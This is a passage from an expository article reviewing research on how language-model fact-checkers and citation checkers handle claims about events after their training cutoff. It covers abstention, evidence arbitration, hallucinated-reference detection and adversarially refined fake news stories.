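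GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the highest accuracy, 73.31%, but gave no verdict on 43.02% of the claims. The accuracy must refer only to claims that received a verdict, since those were just 57% of the total. The last column below is calculated on that basis.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Wrong verdicts, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 15.2% |
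| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o made far fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but it also gave correct verdicts on fewer claims, 42% compared with 58%. If the penalty for a wrong verdict is 1, GPT-4o is the better choice only when the penalty for abstaining is less than about 0.39. Mixtral abstained on more than a third of the claims and was still barely better than chance on the rest, so a model that abstains often does not necessarily abstain on the claims it would get wrong.

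Other evidence also suggests that the models did not abstain more often when claims were harder. All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions (64.8% versus 78.8% for GPT-4o), but they did not consistently abstain more often on the factual claims.

The results were more hopeful for another 3,033 claims that Saju and colleagues collected, dated from August 2024 to February 2025. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 51.6% of these, and the rate for GPT-3.5 doubled to 34.7%. The researchers suggest that these two models may have recognised the limits of their knowledge. The rates for the open models changed less.

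Even so, GPT-4o gave a verdict on 917 of the 1,970 claims about events after its cutoff, and 83.5% of those verdicts were correct. It may still have often rejected true news. Fact-checkers tend to investigate suspicious claims, so a model can score well on fact-checked claims by answering "false" often. Saju and colleagues do not report how many true post-cutoff claims each model rejected.

### Larger judges that abstain more

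It is hard to tell whether a model working from memory was right to abstain, because nobody can see exactly what it knows. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving every model the same evidence. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims from fact-checking organisations: 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. Each claim came with a packet of passages, usually eight, that mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. The models could not search, and the prompt told them not to use their own knowledge.

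| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts (of 300) | 186 | 156 |
| "Not enough information" | 93 | 151 |
| Decisive verdicts | 203 | 146 |
| Decisive verdicts that were correct | 75% | 81% |
| Supported claims judged correctly (of 105) | 72 | 44 |

The model with 27 billion parameters did worse overall because it abstained more. One claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had each received eight months in jail. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim and noted the missing names as a minor gap. The larger one answered "not enough information".

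The larger model's answer fits the prompt, which required evidence for the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues think the model may have applied this instruction more strictly than the annotators applied their own standard. They developed the prompt using the smaller model and did not test other wordings, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Whether the larger model was the worse judge depends on how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong verdict. The larger model gave 28 wrong decisive verdicts, compared with 50 for the smaller one. If all wrong verdicts are equally bad and all abstentions are equally bad, the larger model does better as long as an abstention is less than about 38% as bad as a wrong verdict.

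Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The smaller model still gave decisive verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger one on 21. Many were correct, perhaps because some passages happened to be relevant or because the models drew on memory despite the instruction.

Comparing the two conditions separates a model's sensitivity to evidence from its general caution. The smaller model's odds of giving a decisive verdict were 203 to 93 with the evidence and 43 to 257 without it, a difference of a factor of about 13. The larger model's odds were 146 to 151 with the evidence and 21 to 279 without it, also a factor of about 13. By this measure, the two models were about equally sensitive to missing evidence, but the larger one was more reluctant to decide in both conditions.

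### Abstentions that come from the software

Sometimes the model reaches a verdict and other software withdraws it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0 through a complete fact-checking system built on Qwen 3.5 9B. They first used small evidence collections in which the search almost always found the right passages.

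The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the datasets label as supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the model had received all the annotated evidence. The model abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave a verdict that validation rules then replaced.

One claim stated that the American holiday Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found a sentence saying that this is the holiday's purpose and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule changed the output to "not enough information" because no passage backed "supported". The rule detected a real inconsistency, but the correct verdict was "refuted".

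Another rule was more damaging because seven of the ten verdicts it withheld had been correct. When a claim contained a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model checked whether the evidence established who had made the statement and when. In one case, the model had correctly refuted a claim about when the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared". The word "declared" triggered the check, which changed the verdict to "not enough information". The software also mistook "states" for a reporting verb in a claim about revenue going to the states of Nigeria.

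Together, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts on the 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65. On the two Wikipedia datasets, they made almost no difference overall. A reader who sees "not enough information" cannot tell whether the evidence was missing or a word triggered a rule.

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten models the same packets of evidence for all 293 claims. The datasets label 215 of these claims as supported or refuted. The number of those that ended without a verdict ranged from 17 for Qwen 3.5 9B to 82 for a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters. Two larger Qwen models, with 27 and 122 billion parameters, had 37 and 28, so abstention did not rise steadily with size. Across all ten models, 85 of the 476 abstentions came from the rules and the rest came from the models themselves. Some of the abstentions may have been justified, because nobody had checked that the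 packets contained enough evidence.

When the system searched all of Wikipedia instead of the small collections, it correctly answered "not enough information" for only 6 of 34 such FEVER claims, down from 24. The small collections often had nothing on a claim's subject, and the model abstained. Wikipedia had pages on the subject but not the fact in question, and the model usually gave a decisive verdict.

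### Does abstention track ignorance?

An abstention is useful when the detector abstains because it lacks the information to judge the claim. A detector may also abstain because its prompt demands strict proof or because a particular word triggers a rule. The output is the same in each case, so a developer can tell the causes apart only by changing one thing at a time.

For a detector that works from memory, this takes two sets of claims and at least two prompts. One set covers facts the model has demonstrably learned, since it answers questions about them correctly and consistently. The other covers events that became public after the model's release. Both sets should mix true and false claims on similar subjects. The prompts should ask for the same outputs but differ in how strongly they encourage caution. The table shows invented abstention rates for two detectors.

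| Detector and prompt | Known facts | New events |
|---|---|---|
| A, neutral prompt | 10% | 60% |
| A, cautious prompt | 40% | 90% |
| B, neutral prompt | 10% | 15% |
| B, cautious prompt | 60% | 65% |

Detector A's odds of abstaining are 13.5 times as high for new events as for known facts, under either prompt. The cautious wording changes how often it abstains, but not how well it separates the two sets. Detector B barely separates them, but its abstentions on new events rise from 15% to 65% with the cautious prompt. Someone who tested it only on new events might conclude that the prompt had taught it to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Testing it on known facts as well guards against this mistake.

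The developer should also count which verdicts the abstentions replace. Wrongful rejections fall if abstentions replace "false" on true claims, but if they mostly replace "true", the detector becomes less useful without becoming fairer to new claims. For a detector that reads documents, the equivalent test is to remove the decisive passage and keep others on the same subject, since leaving only unrelated passages makes it too easy to notice that something is missing.

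If a prompt's wording only makes a detector more or less cautious, a developer can compensate by adjusting the threshold. But wording can also change which answers receive higher confidence, and adjusting the threshold can't repair a bad ranking. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked models to check their own answers using two differently worded prompts. On TruthfulQA, the confidence of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.548 with one prompt and 0.620 with the other, where 0.5 is chance level. A score based on the probabilities the model gave its answers, with no extra check, reached 0.611. For this small model, the extra check was therefore clearly worse than the probability-based score with one prompt and slightly better with the other. Tests of a detector's wording should therefore cover the order of the confidence scores as well as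 the number of abstentions.

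## Looking up a claim the model does not recognise

The cutoff label warns readers not to rely on the model's memory, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A detector with a search tool can respond to the label by looking the claim up. Even then, the model sometimes rejects the claim after the search finds the right evidence, and the detector sometimes concludes that someone made the claim up because the search found nothing.

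### Rejecting a claim in spite of the evidence

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* uses a test called PAVE to measure how often models ignore correct evidence. Seven models first judged each claim several times from memory. A verdict counted as confident if every run agreed and uncertain if they differed. Each verdict could also be right or wrong, which gave four possible states. The distinction matters because a confidently wrong model may respond to evidence differently from an uncertain one.

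For news, the researchers collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's current-events pages for 2024 and 2025. Every event came after the training cutoffs of all seven models, and the researchers kept only claims that the models had got wrong from memory. They then gave the models text from the source Wikipedia cites and asked again. In a separate test on claims from fact-checking sites, they gave models misleading evidence, which GPT-4o had produced by altering the real evidence. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy before and after the models were given the added text.

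| Model | True news claims still wrong after correct evidence | Correct verdicts on fact-check claims lost to misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 75.45% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.57% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.68% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.04% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.78% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.47% | 49.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.67% | 69.3% |

After a successful search, Gemini still rejected 73.57% of the true claims it had wrongly rejected from memory. This is not the share of all true news that Gemini would reject, because the test left out new claims that the models had accepted from memory.

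Every claim in the news test was true, so a model that answered "true" whenever it saw a passage would have scored perfectly. Llama3-8B's apparent lead on news is therefore weak evidence that it judges claims well. On the fact-check claims, it got 61.25% right from memory but only 18.80% right after reading misleading evidence.

Correct evidence fixed only about a third of Llama's errors on the fact-check claims, so the model may not simply follow whatever passage it is given. A tendency to answer "true" whenever a passage is present would explain all three results, because it would correct the wrongful rejections, leave the wrongful acceptances unchanged and turn many correct rejections into errors. This is an inference from the totals, but it is a good reason to include false claims in any test of search.

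DeepSeek-V3 balanced memory and evidence best on the fact-check claims, but it still rejected more than two in five of the news claims when given the source. It corrected 68% of its uncertain rejections and 47% of its confident ones. Qwen3-32B did the opposite, correcting 79% of its uncertain rejections and 91% of its confident ones, so detector designers can't assume that uncertain rejections will be easier to correct. All seven models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter version balanced memory and evidence far better than the 8-billion one.

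The researchers excluded new claims that models got right from memory because it is hard to tell knowledge from a lucky guess. In one such case, GPT-4o-mini endorsed a claim that Everton would play their last match at Goodison Park on 18 May 2025. It gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023 but called the date plausible. The claim was true, but the model could not have learned the date from its training data, and it might have endorsed a different plausible date too.

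### Choosing between memory and evidence

PAVE comes with a method for deciding whether to keep the closed-book verdict or use the one based on evidence. The model judges the claim five times without the evidence and five times with it, each time giving a probability p that the claim is true. The method then measures how much the runs in each condition disagree:

J = H(average p) − average of H(p)

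H is the uncertainty in a single probability, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. Two runs at 90% and 10% give a J of 0.53. Two runs at 50% give 0, so a model that is unsure in the same way every time counts as stable. The method keeps the closed-book verdict if

J(without evidence) − J(with evidence) ≤ τ

and otherwise follows the evidence. The threshold τ was between −0.08 and −0.06 in the tests, so the evidence wins unless it makes the model's answers clearly less stable.

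In one case, the model consistently accepted a claim about school arrests and graduation, with a J of 0.001. The retrieved text raised J to 0.224, and the method kept the original verdict. In another case, the claim was that Michigan had lost 160,000 jobs to trade agreements. J fell from 0.144 to 0.017 when the model read the evidence, so the method followed the evidence. But much of that evidence only repeated the claim, and a passage that repeated a false claim might make the model's answers just as consistent.

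Pham and Tran's proof about symmetric measures of conflict does not rule out this method, because swapping the two conditions changes the result. But the gains were modest. The researchers compared the method with up to eight others on six models, averaging each method's accuracy with correct and incorrect evidence. It came first on four models, by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points, and second on Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with correct evidence, its accuracy never exceeded 69.1%, on a task where guessing is right about half the time.

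The method also gives the detector the wrong options for most news, because a stable closed-book verdict means little for an event after the training cutoff. A detector with access to the date should either follow the evidence or give no verdict.

### One missing record

References are a useful test of search because each one names a document that either exists or does not. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested citation checkers on 1,119 references, mostly to machine-learning papers. Just under half were real, and the rest had at least one fabricated element, such as a false title, a swapped author list or the wrong conference.

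Working from memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 78.1% of the hallucinated references and 12.7% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues then let it call bibtex-updater, a program that compares a reference with several databases. With the program, the model flagged 99.0% of the hallucinated references, but also 43.1% of the real ones.

If 2% of references are hallucinated, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, about 11% of the flags Sonnet raises from memory would be correct. With the program, only about 4.5% would be. The model would catch almost every fabrication, but someone would have to check about 22 flags to find each one.

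Kim and colleagues blame the way models use lookup results. A model tends to flag a reference as soon as one lookup finds no match, even though databases are incomplete and cover different papers. To isolate this effect, the researchers looked up every reference in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv without a language model, then applied three rules to the same results. The last column is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a reference is hallucinated.

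| Flag the reference if | Real references flagged | Hallucinated references flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks the title | 72.9% | 83.5% | 1.1 |
| Fewer than half the databases have it | 20.1% | 41.7% | 2.1 |
| All three databases lack it | 4.9% | 25.1% | 5.1 |

A single missing record is almost no evidence of hallucination here. Requiring all three records to be missing removes most of the false alarms but misses three quarters of the hallucinated references, because many of them attach false details to a real title. To catch those, a checker has to look for contradictions in the records it finds. The bibtex-updater program checks for both missing records and contradictions, and on its own it flagged 82.0% of the hallucinated references and 5.1% of the real ones.

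Sometimes a lookup returns no record because the request failed. During the tests, the database Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key, and OpenAlex had begun to require a key in early 2026. A checker that records such an error as "no match" will treat a failed lookup as evidence of fabrication.

Lookups worked much better on 341 citations that ChatGPT had written on a wide range of subjects. Of these, 172 were real journal articles that the databases covered well. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 28.5% of the real citations from memory, but only 4.5% when it could use bibtex-updater. With the same tool, it had wrongly flagged 47.0% of the real machine-learning references. So a search can keep the model from wrongly flagging real papers when the databases have clean records of them.

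### Searching only when necessary

Kim and colleagues also built a two-stage checker. In the first stage, bibtex-updater checked all 1,119 references, settled 882 and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five lookups for each. Sonnet classified 151 as hallucinated and 2 as real, and left 84 undecided. Counting the undecided references as hallucinated gave a detection rate of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. If 2% of references were hallucinated, about 35% of the flags would be correct, compared with 4.5% when Sonnet checked every reference with the same program.

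The low false-positive rate came mainly from the first stage, because Sonnet cleared only two references. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and some of the tool's checks match the benchmark's categories, so they treat the result as an upper bound. On a second set of 831 references, the false-positive rate was 5.8%.

Most of the real papers date from 2021 to 2023, so databases had had years to index them. A paper from last week would be more likely to reach the second stage and remain undecided there, and the checker would then count it as hallucinated. Leaving undecided references without a verdict would avoid this, and it barely reduced performance in the test. Among the references that received a verdict, the detection rate was 98.9% and the false-positive rate was again 3.7%. Kim and colleagues also tried reminding the model of its training cutoff. The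 reminder reduced false alarms mostly because the model abstained more often, whereas a search can settle some of the claims.

### What conferences did with the flags

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, screened the references in the 19,525 papers submitted for 2026. Software extracted each paper's references and looked them up in several databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) reports that the system had a "significant false positive rate" but gives no figure. For example, the system flagged real papers with non-English titles if the submission's authors had translated the titles into English.

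The organisers therefore used flags only to decide what people should check. The area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, reviewed the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then checked them all by hand. At least three people examined each flagged paper. The conference rejected papers only after confirming a hallucinated reference, and authors could appeal.

ACL, a conference on language technology, followed a similar process with papers it had already accepted for 2026. Software flagged possible problems, and experts reviewed each flagged citation before the conference rejected more than 100 papers.

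*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, manually checked 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated, or about 6%. Some of the other 434 may also have been hallucinated, because the researchers counted only references with verifiably fabricated details. One confirmed case had a real title and the right conference, but every listed author was wrong and no paper in the proceedings started on the page given. That is much stronger evidence than a missing record, because the reference contradicts a document that anyone can open.

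Several unmatched references in one paper are also stronger evidence of hallucination than a single one. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined papers from ACL and related conferences and found that every paper with nine or more suspicious references contained at least one real hallucination. However, missing records are not independent evidence if a single cause, such as translated titles, could explain them all.

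### A third verdict for citations

Many citation checkers return only "real" or "fake". *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, which can also return "potential", meaning that a person should look at the reference. CiteTracer searches a store of known papers, then any link in the reference, then eight academic databases, and finally the web. It stops as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is real. This reverses the rule that caused HALLMARK's false alarms, because one good match can clear a reference even if it is missing from other sources.

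Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 807 fabricated citations from 647 papers that ICLR had rejected. It labelled 796 as hallucinated and the other 11 as "potential". Of 150 fabricated citations from another conference, it labelled 133 as hallucinated and the other 17 as "potential".

These results have the opposite weakness to PAVE's news test. All 957 citations were fabricated, so a checker that labelled every reference as fabricated would have scored 100%. The conferences had also already identified these citations, which probably makes them easier to catch than fabrications that went undetected.

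Another test by Li and colleagues did include real references, taken from recent computer-science papers. The table shows the results when the checkers received each reference as structured data.

| Checker | Real references called hallucinated (of 1,023) | Hallucinated references called real (of 1,156) |
|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 34 (3.3%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 (5.9%) | 36 (3.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 (2.3%) | 106 (9.2%) |
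| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 (2.5%) | 448 (38.8%) |

When CiteTracer read the references from a PDF, it labelled 69 of 1,015 real ones (6.8%) as hallucinated. Claude Opus 4.7 made this mistake on only 20, but it accepted 168 of 1,132 hallucinated references, while CiteTracer accepted 2.

These rates do not cover papers too new to appear in any database, because Li and colleagues used a real reference only if at least one public source could confirm it.

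CiteTracer's third verdict, "potential", covers variants of an author's name (such as Kate for Katherine), non-academic sources (such as blog posts), and minor details that no database records (such as a volume number). It was not designed for new papers. If CiteTracer finds no evidence that a paper exists, it sends the reference to the part of the system that judges hallucinations, so a new paper could still be labelled "hallucinated".

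Models also don't always use a third verdict when it is offered. In the test, "potential" was the right answer for 271 references, but GPT-5.5 chose it for only 78 and called 174 hallucinated. CiteTracer got all 271 right, but its score for this category fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100 when Li and colleagues replaced its three specialised judges with a single general one.

### When a missing record is evidence

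As with a gap in a model's memory, what matters is how often the search would also find nothing for a true claim:

P(nothing found | true) = 1 − P(recorded by now) × P(search finds it | recorded)

Suppose 95% of true claims about new presidents are in the news within a day, and a search tool finds 80% of those. A day after the event, a search would then find nothing for 24% of true claims. If it always finds nothing for false claims, an empty result multiplies the odds that the claim is false by about four. An hour after the event, perhaps only 10% of true claims would be in the news. The search would then miss 92% of true claims, and an empty result would multiply the odds by less than 1.1.

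The second probability in the formula matters too. For instance, when Perplexity rejected the claim that Maduro had been captured, reports of his capture already existed. The first probability is the problem for a claim that a village council elected a new chair last night, because a report may never appear online.

*A new methodology for comparing Google Scholar and Scopus* (2015) found that Scopus, a large commercial database, typically added articles about two months after Google Scholar did. A quarter took more than about four months, and roughly 10% of the citing articles took over a year. The table uses these delays to show how strongly a reference's absence from Scopus suggests that it is fabricated, assuming that 2% of references are fabricated and that fabricated articles never appear in Scopus.

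| Time since Google Scholar listed the article | Real articles still missing from Scopus | Absence multiplies the odds of fabrication by | Probability of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 2 | 4% |
| 4 months | 25% | 4 | 8% |
| 1 year | 10% | 10 | 17% |

Even after a year, absence from Scopus would not by itself justify calling a reference fabricated. These measurements are old, and Scopus may be faster now. Google Scholar was much faster even then. *Google Scholar as a data source for research assessment* (2018) reports that Google Scholar listed one journal's new articles within one to three days. A month-old article from that journal was therefore far more suspicious if it was missing from Google Scholar than if it was missing from Scopus.

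According to Kim and colleagues, new arXiv preprints take weeks to months to reach Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex, which current checkers use. arXiv lists the preprints immediately but does not list the versions that journals and conferences later publish. A checker should therefore search arXiv for a preprint from last week and give little weight to its absence from the other databases.

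An older paper may still be missing from a database. *MagTrace* (2026), which checks citations in research on magnetism, searches OpenAlex after Crossref because Crossref covers older work poorly. It also checks separately whether a reference's identifier works and whether the paper exists, so a mistyped identifier does not count as a fabrication. MagTrace left 41 of 589 citations unscored because the closest matching title was too similar to reject but too different to accept.

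Large audits can allow for gaps in the databases by counting only the rise in unmatched references above the rate from before language models, an approach that *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes. The earlier rate estimates how often the databases miss real references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) tracks the unmatched share over time, and its manual checks traced some unmatched references to formatting errors and works that the main databases do not index. The method can estimate how many references are fabricated, but it cannot identify which ones.

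Web archives have gaps as well. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) classifies a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine has no archived copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of the links from ten models were hallucinated. But the test would also count a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it, and the archive has had less time to copy recent pages.

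Rao and colleagues' link checker has a separate "unknown" output for links that neither load nor return a plain "not found" error. When they tried 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% led to pages that were live or were only blocking automated visitors, so calling them all hallucinated would have been wrong in most cases.

For the same reason, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends that a person review failed lookups before anyone rejects the reference. To make that review possible, a detector should report where and when it searched, for example "no record in Crossref or OpenAlex as of 5 December 2026". A reader who repeats the search in March and still finds nothing will have better reason to doubt that the paper exists.

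## False claims about recent events

A detector that relies on dates alone labels the invented claim "Parliament passed the Rainwater Act last week" as "after the training cutoff", just as it would if the act were real. The main objection to the cutoff label is that anyone can add a recent date to a falsehood and get this much milder label instead of "false". New fakes are also common. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity fact-checks.

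### What a model can refute without the news

A claim about an event after a model's cutoff can still contradict something the model learned earlier. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested how often this happens with invented claims. They used eight subjects on which GPT-4o-mini (October 2023 cutoff) reported no reliable knowledge, such as the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. GPT-4o wrote 800 false claims about these subjects, and GPT-4o-mini judged each one and gave the basis for its judgement.

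| Basis that the model gave | Claims (of 800) |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge sufficient to refute the claim | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| A specific fact from training | 1 |

For example, a model doesn't need news from the 2024 World Economic Forum to reject a claim that the forum implants microchips in people. The forum has attracted conspiracy theories for years, and the share of claims that the model had no basis for judging was only 17% for the forum, compared with between 55% and 63% for the Olympics, the bridge and two other subjects.

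These figures are the model's own reports, but its ratings in a later experiment suggest that they are informative. On a believability scale from 1 to 7, it rated true claims 4.03 on average, false claims it had no basis for judging 3.75, and false claims it could refute from general knowledge about 2.76. A more serious limitation is that all 800 claims were false, so the test doesn't show how many true claims the model would also have "refuted" from general knowledge.

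He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, studied 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025 that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Six models wrote a fact-check of each claim from memory. Software then matched the evidence in the model's article with the evidence in the professional one and computed

score = (total similarity of the matched pairs) / (number of items in the professional article)

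A model loses points for every piece of evidence it misses. Depending on the model, between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims passed the threshold on all three similarity measures that He and colleagues used. The highest figure belongs to a Qwen model with no published cutoff, which may have been trained on material from late 2025. The four models with published cutoffs ranged from 17.09% to 22.97%.

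One of these claims was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. He was born in March 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so the claim is very doubtful, although an ineligible person could still announce a run. Another claim was that British residents over 60 can get a free television licence for life. The models could recall that the age is 75, but the rule might have changed since their training.

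Prior knowledge can also support a claim. A post from December 2025 reported that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The cancellation was real, but it happened in Scarborough in 2022, so the models could confirm it from memory.

### A label for when general knowledge is silent

A narrower cutoff label would require two things. The date rule must apply, and the model must know nothing durable that settles the claim. Durable knowledge means facts that cannot have changed since the cutoff, or are extremely unlikely to have done so. The detector would then return:

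- "false" if durable knowledge rules the claim out
- "true" if durable knowledge establishes it
- "possibly after the training cutoff" if durable knowledge does neither

A date of birth and the view from the Moon are durable facts, but the name of a president can change. A claim about a new president would therefore keep the label "possibly after the training cutoff" and also get the label "contradicts prior knowledge". The detector must not treat a sense that something would be unprecedented as durable knowledge either, or it could again reject an event like Maduro's capture.

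A label based only on dates would cover all 800 of Guo and colleagues' claims. The narrower label would cover 429 of them, or 54%, if the model's general knowledge was durable in every case where its output indicated that it had some. The detector would report the other 46% as false.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how many true claims the detector would also label as false. The table assumes equal numbers of true and false recent claims, and the rates in the first column are invented.

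| True claims the detector wrongly refutes | Labelled claims that are false | "False" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 90% |
| 30% | 44% | 61% |

The narrower label would resolve much of the objection at 5%, but at 30% it would bring back the wrongful rejections it is meant to prevent.

A detector may mistake surprising but true news for a false claim. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, had language models rate the plausibility of NBC News stories from March 2024, after the models' cutoffs. The true stories averaged 7.8 out of 10, but some scored as low as 3.3. GPT-4o gave low scores to a report about Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign and to one about the White House responding to a *Sesame Street* character's tweet on inflation. Both stories were surprising, but neither contradicted a fact unlikely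 to change after the cutoff. A developer should make the model name the fact that refutes a claim, and keep the "possibly after the training cutoff" label if it can't.

### Judging by style

A model that has no facts about a claim might still get some evidence from how the claim is written. Guo and colleagues analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted the persuasion strategies in them into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy. They gave models a summary of how common each group is and which groups tend to occur together. One version of the summary included a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false.

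In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini rated 240 of the false claims and 40 true ones, answering as 50 simulated American adults. Without a briefing, it rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones on average. The briefing with the reminder widened this gap to 2.06 points and raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.812. Only asking the model to consider whether each claim was accurate did not help.

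The table shows average ratings for the true claims and for the false claims that each model had no basis for judging.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true | GPT-4o-mini: false | Gemini 2.5 Flash: true | Gemini 2.5 Flash: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 5.26 | 4.38 |
| Persuasion strategies | 4.20 | 2.90 | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Strategies and reminder | 4.69 | 3.03 | 5.40 | 3.44 |

When the briefing left out the reminder, Gemini rated true claims as less credible than before, but its ratings of false claims didn't change. A detector briefed this way would reject more true claims without catching more false ones. With the reminder, both models judged both kinds of claims more accurately.

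The experiment probably makes style look more useful than it is. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 false claims with guidance from the same research on persuasion strategies, whereas the true claims came from news outlets and official sources, so style and truth were linked. That link may not hold in practice, because a false claim can use the flat wording of a news agency and a true one can be frightening.

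Guo and colleagues also tested the briefings on 749 American adults, some of whom received none. The full briefing widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics, and average belief in true claims was almost identical with every briefing. A detector might use style to help decide which labelled claims a person should check first, but style is not a good enough reason to call a claim false.

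### Fakes made from real news

A careful liar can avoid both suspicious wording and claims that general knowledge would refute. Chen and colleagues produced fakes of this kind by having GPT-4o insert "believable factual errors" into the NBC stories. They used a second prompt to check that each new version contradicted the original. A detector with access to other news stories then rated each version and explained what was wrong with it, and GPT-4o used the explanation to write a more convincing fake. The process ran for six rounds.

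One story reported a low turnout in Iran's parliamentary election, the first since the 2022 protests over mandatory headscarves. GPT-4o first changed the country to Saudi Arabia, and the detector gave this version 2.06 out of 10 because Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. The fifth-round version was set in Iran again but gave the wrong day for the vote and the wrong cause for the protests, and it scored 9.17.

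The table shows how well GPT-4o could separate the real stories from the fakes, measured by AUROC.

| Information available to GPT-4o | Fakes from the first round | Fakes from the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.585 | 0.488 |
| A collection of news from March 2024 | 0.824 | 0.649 |
| Google search results | 0.931 | 0.861 |

From memory, GPT-4o was barely better than chance at detecting even the first fakes, so fooling it would not have required all six rounds. The narrower label, "possibly after the training cutoff", would apply to most of these stories, both real and fake. A detector forced to choose between "true" and "false" would do no better at separating them. When the AUROC is 0.5, catching 60% of the fakes means rejecting about 60% of the real stories as well. Using the label here sacrifices very little detection, because the model could barely detect the fakes.

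Search restored most of that ability, and people with access to Google judged 99% of a sample of 100 stories correctly. So the appropriate response to the label is to search, or to hold the claim back until someone can check it. If software publishes every claim that gets the cutoff label, the objection is correct and liars will benefit.

### Why accuracy rises in one test and falls in another

A cutoff label would be unnecessary if models could judge recent claims as well as old ones, but studies disagree about whether they can. Chen and colleagues tested models without search on 9,244 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, dated from 2015 to August 2024. Detection was better for later claims and kept improving for claims dated after the models' knowledge ended in late 2023. On 3,212 claims from Snopes, another fact-checking site, GPT-4o was nearly perfect on old claims but did worse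 on those near or after its cutoff.

Chen and colleagues attribute the PolitiFact result to surface patterns. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, also did better on recent claims after they trained it for the task, although it contains far less knowledge of the world. The trend remained when they removed the speaker and date or reworded the claims. They also read some of the false claims. Older ones often required research in public records to check, while recent ones were more sensational and easier to reject with common sense.

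In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's macro-F1 dropped from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from 2025. Its share of "unknown" answers rose from 7.53% to 29.00%, so some of the drop may reflect caution, depending on how the score treats those answers. Caution is probably not the whole explanation, because the correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the truth also fell, from 0.405 to −0.022, where 0 is no better than guessing. The macro-F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the test, fell less, from 72.91% to 64.36%.

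The choice of claims could produce both results. Let s be the share of claims that a model can judge from style or general knowledge, and let a be its accuracy on them. Let b be its accuracy on the rest, which require specific facts. Then

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

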